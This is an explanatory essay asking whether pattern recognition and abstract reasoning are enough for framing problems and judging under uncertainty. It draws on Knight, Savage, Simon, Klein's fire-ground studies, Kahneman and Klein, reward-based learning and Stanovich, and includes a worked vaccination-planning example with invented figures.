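# Are pattern recognition and abstract reasoning enough to frame problems and judge under uncertainty?

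## What the question asks, with a worked case

People use problem structuring and judgement when they must decide something and nobody has defined the problem for them. Problem structuring, or framing, means deciding what the problem is: whose it is, which factors matter, which options exist and what would count as success. Judgement means reaching a defensible decision when no rule or calculation settles it. Doctors, ministers and company directors need both, and they often have to act without knowing the odds.

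One view holds that framing problems and judging under uncertainty both consist of pattern recognition and abstract reasoning. Pattern recognition is identifying a new situation as a familiar kind and recalling what goes with that kind, as when a nurse sees a rash and thinks of measles. Abstract reasoning is finding and applying relations among elements, regardless of what the elements are. Matrix puzzles, in which the test-taker works out the missing figure in a grid of shapes, require it, as do the tasks in ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests for AI systems.

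Opponents think something more is needed but disagree about what. Some say it is a separate skill that people can learn. Others argue that formal reasoning cannot frame the problems it is applied to. Still others argue that good judgement requires values and a person who is accountable for the result. This last group often appeals to practical wisdom (phronesis), Aristotle's name for the capacity to see what a particular situation calls for and to choose it for good ends.

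The dispute is about both people and machines, and an answer for one may not hold for the other. Framing problems might be a distinct capacity in people, while an AI system gets the same results in another way. Or people might frame problems using only pattern recognition and abstract reasoning, while a particular AI system frames them badly because it has been exposed to too few relevant situations.

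### From a messy situation to a decision

Turekian, Gabel and Martin (2026), in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI*, describe a student who uses generative AI to evaluate a vaccination strategy. The analysis is clear, well organised and based on global evidence, but the strategy would almost certainly fail because the area has unreliable refrigeration along the supply route, intermittent electricity and little public trust. Turekian and colleagues see this as a lapse of contextual judgment, the ability to "determine what matters, for whom, and under what circumstances". The example is useful because it shows exactly where the decision went wrong, but it is an illustration in an opinion piece and not evidence of how often AI systems fail in this way.

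Getting from a messy situation to a decision takes several steps. Someone first has to notice that something needs attention, perhaps because a district nurse mentions power cuts. A planner then frames the problem, perhaps as delivering doses or as persuading families to accept them. She generates options, estimates what each would achieve and how likely that is, weighs the results against one another, and acts. Afterwards she revises her estimates or the way she framed the problem. Real decisions rarely follow this order. For example, a planner may not notice the problem until a pilot fails.

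School exercises start in the middle of this sequence, with the problem and the measure of success already given. An ill-structured problem lacks a goal, options or a test of success at the start. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, thought that ordinary problem-solving could cope with these problems too. The student's assignment had a goal, but no one had mentioned refrigerators. To think of them, he needed unprompted recognition, which is the ability to see what kind of problem a situation poses without any cue in the request.

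Metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking, matters at every step. A planner uses it when she notices that she has no idea how the clinics store their vaccines. Calibration is a related but narrower notion, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If she gives each of many refrigerators a 70% chance of lasting the summer and about 70% of them do, her estimates are well calibrated, even if she is working on the wrong problem.

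### Wicked problems, uncertainty and small worlds

Some problems stay ill-structured however long people study them. Writing about social planning in 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called these problems "wicked", meaning resistant to solution, and contrasted them with "tame" problems such as those in mathematics or chess. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no clear point at which the work is finished. Its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and planners cannot practice on it, because every attempt has consequences. It may also be a symptom of another problem. Distrust of a vaccination campaign is a good example. It might stem from an earlier campaign that went badly or from a quarrel with the government unrelated to medicine, and the explanation people choose largely determines the remedy.

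In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight addressed something narrower, the kind of ignorance a decider faces. He started from how people arrive at a probability. They can calculate it for a fair die, but for fires they have to count past cases. Champagne makers also count how many bottles burst, and because the proportion is steady, they can treat the loss as a fixed cost like labour or glass. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works can neither calculate nor count, because too few cases resemble his closely enough to form a group. Knight reserved the word risk for what people can measure in one of these ways and called the rest uncertainty. Under risk, the decider knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, while under uncertainty she does not know the probabilities and perhaps not even the outcomes.

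Some later writers distinguish ambiguity from uncertainty. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted decisions, uses "ambiguity" for cases where the probabilities are unknown but knowable in principle, and reserves "uncertainty" for ill-defined settings. The refrigerators are a case of ambiguity in this sense because somebody could test them, while the effect on public trust of a rumour nobody has thought of yet is a case of uncertainty.

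Knight's distinction bears on pattern recognition because he traced uncertainty to the lack of a class to which the case belongs, and pattern recognition assigns cases to classes. Pattern recognition may still help under uncertainty, since Knight also wrote that nothing is absolutely unique and that people can always form a class if they accept a loose enough likeness. He thought that everyday judgement draws on past experience as a whole, much as people estimate a distance by eye, and a defender of the recognition view could accept that account.

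Some of what Knight wrote also supports the other side. He insisted that a businessman judges both the outcome and how far to rely on his own estimate of it. The second judgement would now be called metacognition. When Knight listed the ways people differ in facing an uncertain future, he separated foresight from planning the means, the ability to carry out plans, confidence and the taste for taking chances. He thought confidence was largely independent of how good the judgement is. He offered these points as observations, without measurements, so they give reasons to look for separate capacities but don't establish that they exist.

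The formal theory of choice comes mostly from the statistician Leonard Savage. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) introduces it with the example of a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. These three options are the acts, and the two possible conditions of the egg, good or rotten, are the states. Each act is defined by its consequence in each state. If a person's preferences among acts obey Savage's axioms, she chooses as if she assigned a probability to each state and a value to each consequence, then picked the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability multiplied by the value of the act's consequence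 in that state.

In Savage's account, the states and acts come from a small world, a simplified situation with a manageable list of states, and people apply the theory inside it. Taken to its limit, the maxim "look before you leap" would require a person to choose one plan for her whole life in light of everything that could happen. Savage thought this "utterly ridiculous", since people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He could give no criteria for selecting small worlds and believed that the selection "may be a matter of judgment and experience". Small worlds are also less self-contained than they look. In his example, a man called Jones chooses between a sedan and a convertible as though each were a sure enjoyment. But the convertible is worth having only if a long holiday somewhere warm goes ahead, and Jones would want neither car if his family were about to fall ill.

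Savage conceded that his theory does not cover the choice of frame. That does not show that choosing a frame takes anything beyond pattern recognition and abstract reasoning, because "judgment and experience" may just be a large stock of patterns. He also remarked that everyone has a lot of practice at choosing frames and that people mostly agree about it, which would fit that reading.

Rittel and Webber counted chess as a tame problem because its rules and goal are fixed. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, says that a game is a small world almost by definition. Yet Savage used chess as an example of something too large to think through. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) makes sense of this by treating size as relative. Its model compares the complexity of the world, N, with the decider's cognitive ability, M. As N/M approaches zero, the decider almost always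 makes the same guess as an ideal Bayesian, who updates probabilities perfectly. When the ratio is larger, even the best available way of learning involves ignorance and rules of thumb.

If a world's size is relative to the reasoner, a more powerful reasoner should find more worlds small. This is perhaps the best reason to expect raw ability to carry over into judgement. But the ideal Bayesian in the model eventually learns which state is true, so the true state must have been among the candidates from the start. More ability helps with a long list of candidates, but the model does not cover a state that nobody listed.

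### The vaccination case in figures

Turekian and colleagues give no numbers, so all the figures here are invented. Plan A depends on refrigerated doses and plan B does not. Each entry is the share of people a plan reaches in a given state. Regret is the gap, in percentage points, between that share and the higher of the two plans' shares in the same state.

| | Refrigeration holds | Refrigeration fails | Largest regret |
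|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 80% (regret 0) | 20% (regret 40) | 40 |
| Plan B | 60% (regret 20) | 60% (regret 0) | 20 |

If p is the chance that refrigeration holds, Plan A reaches 80p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 60p per cent of people on average. Plan B reaches 60 per cent whatever happens, so Plan A reaches more people on average only if p exceeds 2/3.

An analyst who leaves refrigeration out of her model has a table with only one column. She compares 80 with 60 and picks plan A, and her arithmetic is correct. If the true chance is 30%, plan A will reach 38% of people on average, 22 percentage points fewer than plan B. Neither the formal theory nor better arithmetic would have helped her find the omission. Binmore points out that Savage's axioms require decisions to be consistent with one another, but don't address whether beliefs are accurate.

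Not every omission is a blunder. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) discusses the old puzzle of ferrying missionaries across a river. A careful planner might allow for a broken oar or a sudden storm, and then the boat springs a leak. People call the plan bad, and the decision analyst replies that a leak had seemed hardly more relevant than many other things anyone would leave out. This reply has some merit, since every frame leaves out nearly everything and an omission looks foolish only after it has done damage. To fault the vaccination analyst, one has to show that she should have considered refrigeration given what she could have known then. That is easy when the vaccines are going to a district with power cuts, but it may not be in other cases. Anyone who wants to test framing faces the same difficulty, because they have to decide what mattered before the outcome is known.

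Now suppose the analyst includes refrigeration in her model and has good records. If 30 of 40 comparable clinics kept their doses cold last summer, she can put p at 0.75, and plan A wins 65 to 60. This is a decision under risk, and she mostly needs good calibration. At p = 0.6, plan A would lose 56 to 60, so a modest error in the estimate would reverse the choice.

Without records she has no basis for p. She could instead compare the plans' largest regrets, a rule Savage proposed in 1951. Plan A could leave her 40 points short of the best available result and plan B only 20, so she picks plan B. The rule is attractive because it needs no probabilities. In a table of two plans and two states, however, it always gives the same choice as treating the states as equally likely (at p = 0.5, plan A averages 50 and plan B 60). A critic could say the rule therefore assumes a probability after all.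 Knight would have accepted this, because he thought someone who has to bet on a draw from an urn, knowing only that it holds red and black balls, must act as if the chances were even. The calculation doesn't determine whether the analyst should use this rule or another, so she still has to make part of the judgement after she has set up the table.

She might also do better to look for a third plan than to argue about p. Like the cook with the saucer, she could test first. She could send someone to check the refrigerators, then choose plan A if they work and plan B if they do not. If the check is free and reliable, this plan reaches (60 + 20p)% of people on average. At p = 2/3, where plans A and B tie at 60%, it reaches a little over 73%. The original table did not include this option, so analysing that table further could not have produced the extra 13 points.

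Distrust changes more of the table than refrigeration did, which only added a column. Both the 80 and the 60 assume that families will accept the vaccine. If half of them refuse, every figure in the table halves and the threshold for plan A stays at 2/3. The comparison between the plans is still correct, but it matters much less because even the better plan can now reach only 40% of people. An analyst who sees this has to frame a new problem. The rows become options such as who gives the injections and which local people are willing to vouch for them. The cells also need a different quantity, and she may want to count how many families come back for a second dose.

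Theorists disagree about how a decider may change course in this way. On Savage's ideal picture, every consideration is already implicit in the small world, so making one explicit cannot alter the choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) accepts that such reversals happen and proposes that deciders enlarge their worlds over time. The standard worry is that people who do so might commit to one act, later prefer an incompatible one, and be sure to lose money if they took both. The paper replies that nobody would take the second after committing to the first. This seems right for the vaccination planner, who will run one campaign. Binmore reaches a similar conclusion by considering surprises. After an event like the credit crunch of 2007–2008, whose implications a person had not thought through, she would be foolish not to think again, and she may reasonably reverse her view of what is likely.

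Both camps can describe the better analyst in their own terms. Those who think recognition is enough will say that she had seen power cuts and wary villages before. Turekian and colleagues partly agree, since they hold that junior staff build up pattern recognition through routine work and that this separates expertise from mere technical competence. Opponents will say that she could have recalled dozens of features of such districts, and that picking out the decisive one took more than recognition. The case alone doesn't show which description is right, partly because the disputed claim has more than one meaning.

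### Three senses of "suffice"

The claim that pattern recognition and abstract reasoning are enough may mean that framing and judgement consist of nothing else. Researchers can test this by studying the process. They can record experts as they work, look for people in whom one ability is intact and the other impaired, or build a computer model that uses only recognition and reasoning and see whether it frames problems as people do. Someone who reasoned well and had ample experience of the field but still persistently missed what mattered would be evidence against the claim. The test requires experience because a brilliant puzzle-solver who has never seen a rural clinic lacks the relevant patterns, so we would expect him to fail even if the claim were true.

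It may instead be a claim that scores on reasoning tests predict who will frame problems and judge well. The measure usually used is cognitive intelligence, meaning what IQ-type tests measure, and abstract reasoning is a large part of it. Psychologists summarise it with the general factor g, a statistical measure that reflects how people who do well on one such test tend to do well on the others. The relevant evidence is correlations and incremental validity, which is how much a second measure improves a prediction already made from a first. If adding a test of judgement to IQ doesn't improve the prediction, IQ is enough for prediction.

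The question may instead be whether practice at recognition and reasoning produces good framing and judgement. Only an experiment that measures transfer can test this. One group would train on puzzles, a comparison group would not, and both would then attempt an ill-structured problem that neither had practised. On a related issue, Turekian and colleagues write that practical wisdom grows out of repeated encounters with uncertainty, feedback and consequence, and cannot simply be taught. Their view is informed testimony, based on Aristotle and on their own careers in technology, university administration and diplomacy, rather than the result of a test.

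Some of the three claims could easily be true while others are false. Suppose a health ministry gives its analysts matrix puzzles and finds that the high scorers ask about refrigeration more often. Prediction would then hold in that ministry. Composition would still be uncertain, because the high scorers might also have had better field postings and learned about refrigerators there. Even if asking about refrigeration takes only pattern recognition, a month of matrix puzzles would not teach anyone to do it, because the puzzles include nothing about clinics.

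The gap between prediction and the other two claims may be even wider for AI systems. People with high reasoning scores tend to have years of schooling and work behind them, and that experience may account for some of the score's power to predict good judgement. A system trained directly on puzzles can get the same score without that experience, so a correlation found in people is weak evidence about what the score means in a machine.

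## The view that recognition and search are enough

Herbert Simon did not think that ill-structured problems required a special kind of thinking. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he compared the term "ill-structured" to "UFO", because people apply both to whatever is left after they have explained the rest. He argued that there is no real boundary between ill-structured and well-structured problems, and that the AI programs of his day already contained the kinds of mechanism needed for both.

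Simon began with what people usually expect of a well-structured problem. It has a definite test for a solution, which a machine could apply. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between, in what Simon called a problem space. She can also represent the possible moves and any knowledge she gains as she works. If the problem involves acting in the world, she can use the representation to predict the effects of each move with complete accuracy. All this takes a practicable amount of computation.

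The General Problem Solver, a program that Simon developed with Allen Newell in the 1950s, worked on problems in this form. It compared the current state with the goal, found a difference between them, applied an operation to reduce that difference, and repeated the process. This procedure is search, and it is also clearly abstract reasoning, because it is the same for logical formulas as for puzzles about missionaries crossing a river.

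Hardly any problem meets all these requirements, and Simon thought that even chess, Rittel and Webber's example of a tame problem, does not. The rules determine a best move in principle, but nobody can compute it, so a player must rely on rough estimates of how good a position is. She cannot take a move back, and her opponent's reply often leaves her with a problem she didn't expect. Simon concluded that chess is well structured within a single move but ill structured over a whole game. He thought the same of design.

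### The architect's house

Simon's architect starts with little more than an instruction to design a house, the size of the family or the number of rooms, and a budget that the architect does not treat as fixed. There is no test of a good solution and no list of possible houses, since the architect might consider anything from a truss roof to a geodesic dome, in wood, marble or even ice.

She first works out some overall figures, such as the floor area. The task then reminds her of other things she must settle early, including the features of the plot, the number of storeys and the type of frame, and of a rough order in which to proceed. She divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roofing, outer covering and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electrics. When she gets to the heating, she recalls the requirements or looks them up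 in a handbook. The system must keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and the walls lose heat at a known rate. She also recalls options, such as the available fuels. The problem is now well structured, and she can solve it by calculation. The solution changes the design, which reminds her of something else, and she moves on to the next small problem.

Two mechanisms alternate in this account. One searches for a solution to the small problem at hand. The other, which Simon called the noticing and evoking mechanism, scans the current state of the problem and any drawings or models, recognises familiar features, and brings in the goals, constraints and options that go with them in memory. Simon expected this alternation because a solver of this type can work on only a few items at a time but may have an enormous memory, so most of that memory is irrelevant at any given moment. Any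 problem that draws on a large memory will therefore seem ill structured to the solver. Simon concluded that the size of the knowledge base may be the only difference between well structured and ill structured problems.

Organisations often work this way too. Simon quoted Sir Oswyn Murray's description, from the 1920s, of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The Sea Lords specified the speed, range and armour they wanted. Naval constructors drafted the hull, and then about fourteen departments in turn added their requirements for engines, guns, torpedoes or signalling. Each department had a fairly well-structured job, and they settled conflicts at round-table meetings. In Simon's terms, the experts together formed the memory. A health ministry could likewise avoid the mistake in the vaccination case by having someone from the supply service look at every plan, so that no single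 person would have to be good at framing.

Critics can reply that this account assumes what it should explain. The evoking mechanism recognises when a piece of information has become relevant and then retrieves it, but telling what is relevant is most of what people mean by framing. The analyst who left out refrigeration presumably knew that vaccines spoil in the heat, but nothing in the assignment brought it to mind. This objection is closely related to the frame problem, the puzzle of how a reasoner can tell which of its beliefs matter without checking them all.

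Simon's answer is implicit in a simplified chess program he described. Its memory consists of pairs, each linking a condition to an action. When the condition appears on the board, the program considers the linked move. It doesn't have to work out what is relevant, because the link already stores that information. In a person, the links would come from experience. For example, an official who has lost a batch of vaccine to a power cut will think of refrigerators when she reads about power cuts.

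This works for situations that resemble earlier ones, but it is less helpful for the first planner who ever has to think of refrigerators. Simon admitted that an important criterion may be overlooked throughout a design because nothing brings it to mind, and that solvers tend to fit new information into the categories they already have, which favours existing formulations. These admissions support the theory as psychology, since people do overlook things in these ways. But they leave it unclear how anyone arrives at a formulation when nothing in memory prompts it. Simon's best suggestion was analogy. He noted that a person may use the proof of one theorem as a guide to proving another, and that programs could already do this kind of thing.

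Simon also discussed the objection that the real work is structuring a problem, before any program starts on it. He and Newell had replied that, if so, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem, because the solver could reuse the structure for the rest. Their reply shows that solving also takes effort, but not that structuring is easy, and planners rarely get a long series of similar tasks. Simon accepted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring, and denied only that this requires a new kind of process.

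### Chess masters and fire commanders

The architect was a hypothetical example, but Simon also had evidence from chess. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often did not consider the best moves (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009). In 1973, William Chase and Simon estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, and that learning them takes about ten years of serious play.

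The observation about mediocre players matters for framing because players can't choose a move they haven't thought of. Part of the grandmaster's superior judgement is a better list of candidate moves, drawn from memory. By 1992 Simon had generalised this into a definition that Kahneman and Klein both endorse: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On this definition, something in the situation reminds the expert of what she already knows, and she uses that knowledge to decide what to do.

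Chess players know what counts as winning, but fire commanders may have to change their goal during an incident. The psychologist Gary Klein began interviewing fire commanders in the 1980s, and his interviews became the best-known test of the recognition view. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the first fire chief Klein met warned him that the interview would be short because the chief did not make decisions.

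*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 fire officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each described at least one difficult incident. The interviewers reconstructed the timelines of 32 incidents and found 156 points at which the officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these (81%), the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the action that went with it. Officers compared options at 18 points (under 12%) and had to invent an option at the other 11. In an account published by the USDA Forest Service, Klein says that the officers made about 80% of the decisions in less than a minute.

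Klein and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. A commander takes in the cues at the scene, considers what may be causing them and what he wants to achieve, and matches all of this to a prototype, a general picture he has formed from many similar fires. The match gives him expectations about what will happen next and a short queue of actions, with the most typical one first. If there is time, he imagines carrying out that action. If it works in his imagination, he does it. If he foresees a problem, he modifies the plan, and if he cannot fix it, he goes on to the next action. He considers the actions one at a time and never compares their merits.

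One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman dangling from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He pictured his crew moving her into position and decided it was too dangerous. Another standard strap had the same drawback. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind, and sent for one. All this took less than a minute. The belt turned out to be too big, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that he could have used a rope. Ropes had gone out of fashion as rescue tools. Even very experienced people evidently face the problem of Simon's dormant criterion.

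Recognition can also change the goal. Another commander went to an apartment building for what he took to be a trash fire in the basement. He found flames in the laundry chute and sent a hose to the second floor to hit them from above. Then he saw smoke at the front eaves. He pictured how the fire must have climbed to the fourth floor and spread along the hall, made search and rescue his main goal, and called for more crews. The front stairs, which had hardly mattered before, now had to stay clear. This is problem framing in a fairly full sense, because he changed both the goal and the factors that counted on his own, using a familiar sign and some reasoning about how fire spreads.

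Besides recognising situations, Klein's experts simulate plans and notice when something is wrong. One officer sprayed what he thought was the seat of a house fire, but the water had less effect than he expected. The house was also getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He attributed the decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought the mismatch itself was the cue, because he knew well how heat, sound and the effect of water normally go together.

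A defender has a reply to both points. Imagining a plan step by step is search along one line instead of many, and de Groot had seen grandmasters do the same. This reply is convincing, because the view always included search. The second reply is that an anomaly is a failed match, so only someone with a stock of patterns can notice one. That explains how the officer noticed that something was wrong, but not why he treated his own confusion as a reason to leave, unless firefighters also learn that as a pattern. Kahneman and Klein similarly hold that experts can detect departures from a pattern, but that people, including experts, are poor at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. If so, skill at recognising situations does not guarantee metacognition.

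One fire described in the interviews, at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. Officers matched only 10 of their 22 decisions there to a prototype, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. They weighed options against each other in 8 of the 22, almost always in a group. This fits the view, on which search should take over when recognition fails. It also means that the overall figure of 81% mostly describes people in familiar situations, even though the researchers had asked for unusual incidents.

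These figures need some caution. They come from officers' memories, and the researchers inferred many of the decision points, sometimes suggested the alternatives themselves, and did not formally check whether two coders would agree. They sensibly asked first about deliberate comparison and accepted other descriptions only when they could not get an account of one. They were studying how officers decide and did not set out to test whether those decisions were good.

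### When to trust experience and when to use a formula

Klein examined when an expert's intuition can be trusted with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. An environment can meet the first condition even if outcomes are uncertain. Poker players never know the next card, but good bets win often enough for skill to develop.

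Nurses in neonatal intensive care work under these conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, and researchers who interviewed them identified cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. In long-term political forecasting, by contrast, Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attributed this to the task, which they considered impossible. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

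Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also tie expertise to accurate feedback on a predictable task, and contrast it with intelligence, which they describe as pure reasoning ability. Even an experienced vaccination planner may have good intuitions about only some parts of her job. She soon finds out whether refrigerators work, but she runs few campaigns, and public trust depends on many things besides what she does. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. On their account, people in an irregular environment still have intuitions, often confident ones, but without skill behind them. A defender of the recognition view can add that people have no separate faculty of judgement to use instead.

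A simple formula often does at least as well as an expert in such settings. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of statistical models, on outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The models were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman and Klein also report a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 studies and clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

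Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. He then fitted a formula for each clinician that predicted their judgements from the same scores. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Presumably the clinicians knew roughly what mattered but applied that knowledge unevenly.

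Kahneman concluded in 2018 that "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible," as quoted in Felin and Holweg's *Theory Is All You Need*. He found it hard to imagine that, with enough data, there would be anything left that only humans can do. Defenders of this advice can also cite the general factor's record in predicting job performance and, more recently, AI systems' forecasting results.

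But someone has to choose the variables and the outcome before anyone can apply a formula. Kahneman and Klein list strict conditions for using one, including confidence in the list of variables, a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and little risk that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. Lenders can meet these conditions, and formulas have largely replaced loan officers, making decisions faster and fairer. The vaccination planner, however, can meet few of the conditions.

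Choosing the variables is perhaps the smaller difficulty, because statistical analysis is better than people at finding weak cues among many candidates, but it can select only from measurements that somebody thought to collect. Choosing the outcome is harder. A bank cannot learn from its loan records whether it should care about defaults or about what happens to its borrowers. Meehl's finding therefore supports less than Kahneman's advice implies. It shows that formulas usually match or beat experts after somebody has framed the problem as one of prediction, and the experts in those studies did not do the framing.

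### Learning the frame from reward and text

In a machine-learning version of the view, no person would need to frame the problem. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent chooses an action based on everything it has observed and done so far, and the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent's objective is to maximise a cumulative total, such as the sum of these rewards. The hypothesis is that, in a rich enough environment, most if not all of the abilities associated with intelligence arise in the service of this one objective.

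"Reward Is Enough" imagines a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To get a lot of reward, the robot would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, remember where things are, follow conversations to predict future mess, and encourage young children to make less of it, all without a designer listing these tasks. AlphaZero, a real program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, whereas earlier researchers had set separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames.

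Problem framing could be another ability of this sort, since an agent that overlooks what matters gets less reward. If a planning system were rewarded for each child it protected, it would have to learn that refrigeration and public distrust matter, or keep failing.

Failure is expensive, though, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. AlphaZero could play millions of games, while a ministry runs only a handful of campaigns. Human text may make up for some of the missing experience, because reports, case notes and inquiries into failures contain a vast number of problems that people have already framed. A language model that learns to predict such text has to learn which considerations people raise in which circumstances. Simon had noted that the programs of his time lacked a very large memory that could keep modifying the problem space.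 A defender today can say that language models have one, and that training on outcomes then teaches them which recalled considerations are worth acting on. Silver and colleagues doubt that text is enough without the outcomes. They argue that people in a rich environment may need language for events that no existing text covers, such as the control of a new disease.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) dismisses the hypothesis as "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that it is repeatedly asserted without specific evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward can explain knowledge, language or generalisation, and calls the attempt a "reductio ad lucrum", a reduction to profit. The complaint about evidence is a little unfair, since AlphaZero is specific evidence. But Go has fixed rules, an unambiguous result and unlimited opportunities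 to practise, so it satisfies Kahneman and Klein's conditions almost perfectly. Success at Go is therefore weak evidence of how well the same approach would handle a vaccination campaign.

Felin and Holweg have a more specific objection to learning from data. They argue that people reason from theories about causes, and that these theories lead them to run experiments that produce new evidence, as with heavier-than-air flight. This objection is stronger against learning from text than against learning from reward, because a reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting. Silver and colleagues include experiments, such as hitting a nut with a rock to see whether it breaks, among the behaviours that reward could explain.

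The choice of goal is harder for the reward view to explain. In reinforcement learning, the agent gets its measure of success from the environment, through the reward signal. For vague goals, Silver and colleagues suggest feedback from people, who can often recognise a good result that they could not have defined. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute that a single number is sufficient. Silver and colleagues had pointed out that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but somebody still has to set the weights, for example by deciding how much doses delivered this year count against the public's trust in the next campaign.

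Defenders can answer that people are in much the same position. Nobody chose to mind hunger or pain, and a planner gets her instructions from a minister. When she stops counting doses and starts counting the families who return for a second dose, she may be pursuing the same higher goal by better means. That is plausible in her case, but if every change of goal is explained as serving some higher reward that nobody has specified, no observation could count against the hypothesis, and the charge of vagueness would be justified.

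## The view that judgement is a further skill that can be learned

The fire officer who pulled his crew out of a burning house had no explanation for the heat and the quiet, and he treated his own confusion as a reason to leave. Some psychologists think this takes metacognition, a skill beyond recognising situations and reasoning about them. They believe researchers can describe the skill and teach it to people, and some hope engineers can build it into machines.

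### When people do not use the reasoning they have

The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined "dysrationalia" for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, he illustrates it with a problem from the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The choices are yes, no and "cannot be determined".

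More than 80% of people choose "cannot be determined", but the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack is a married person looking at her. Most people can work this out when "cannot be determined" is not among the choices, or when someone tells them to consider every possibility. They have the ability but don't notice that the problem requires it, and Stanovich reports that people with high IQs are only slightly more likely to notice.

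To explain this, Stanovich (2011) divides deliberate thought into an algorithmic mind and a reflective mind in *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*. Psychologists had already separated automatic thinking from deliberate thought, which Evans and Stanovich (2013) call Type 2 processing. Type 2 processing supports hypothetical thinking and relies heavily on working memory. According to the book's description at the online bookshop buybook.tw, the algorithmic mind keeps a simulation going, and the reflective mind detects the need to interrupt automatic thinking and start one. In Levesque's problem, the algorithmic mind lets a person suppose that Anne is married without mistaking this for a fact, and the reflective mind prompts the person to try the supposition. People taking an intelligence test are told what to do and asked to try their best, so the test mostly measures how well they can reason.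 It is less informative about when they reason or for what purpose.

Stanovich and his colleague Richard West showed how much the goal matters by asking Americans about a dangerous car. One group read that a German model was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle, and 78.4% wanted to ban its sale in the United States. Another group read the same about a Ford Explorer, and 51.4% thought Germany should ban its sale there. The two groups could presumably reason equally well, but they differed in whose interests came to mind first. Stanovich says this bias is independent of measured intelligence.

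He also thinks that people often lack "mindware", the psychologist David Perkins's term for the rules and strategies that good thinking draws on. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the one who is ill and about 50 of the 999 who are not will test positive, so the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 1 in 51, or 2%. The most common estimate is 95%. Few people work out the right answer unaided, but a teacher can explain it in minutes.

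Mindware is good evidence that part of judgement can be learned. Simon could accept this part of Stanovich's account most easily, since a learned rule that comes to mind in the right kind of case is what he meant by noticing and evoking. The same explanation partly works for Levesque's problem, because after a few such puzzles a person may learn to treat "cannot be determined" as a cue to try both possibilities.

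Levesque's problem is also much simpler than the vaccination case, because it names Anne, who must be either married or unmarried, whereas refrigeration appeared nowhere in the analyst's table. Stanovich's distinction explains why people stop thinking too soon, but it explains less about how they think of a factor that nobody has mentioned.

### Practical intelligence and tacit knowledge

The psychologist Robert Sternberg has claimed since the 1980s that practical intelligence is distinct from the analytical ability that IQ tests measure. He defines practical intelligence as the ability to cope with everyday settings by adapting to them, changing them or leaving them for better ones. It depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up from experience, usually without instruction. A health official might learn this way which district officers will admit that a refrigerator is broken,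 and how to ask so that they do.

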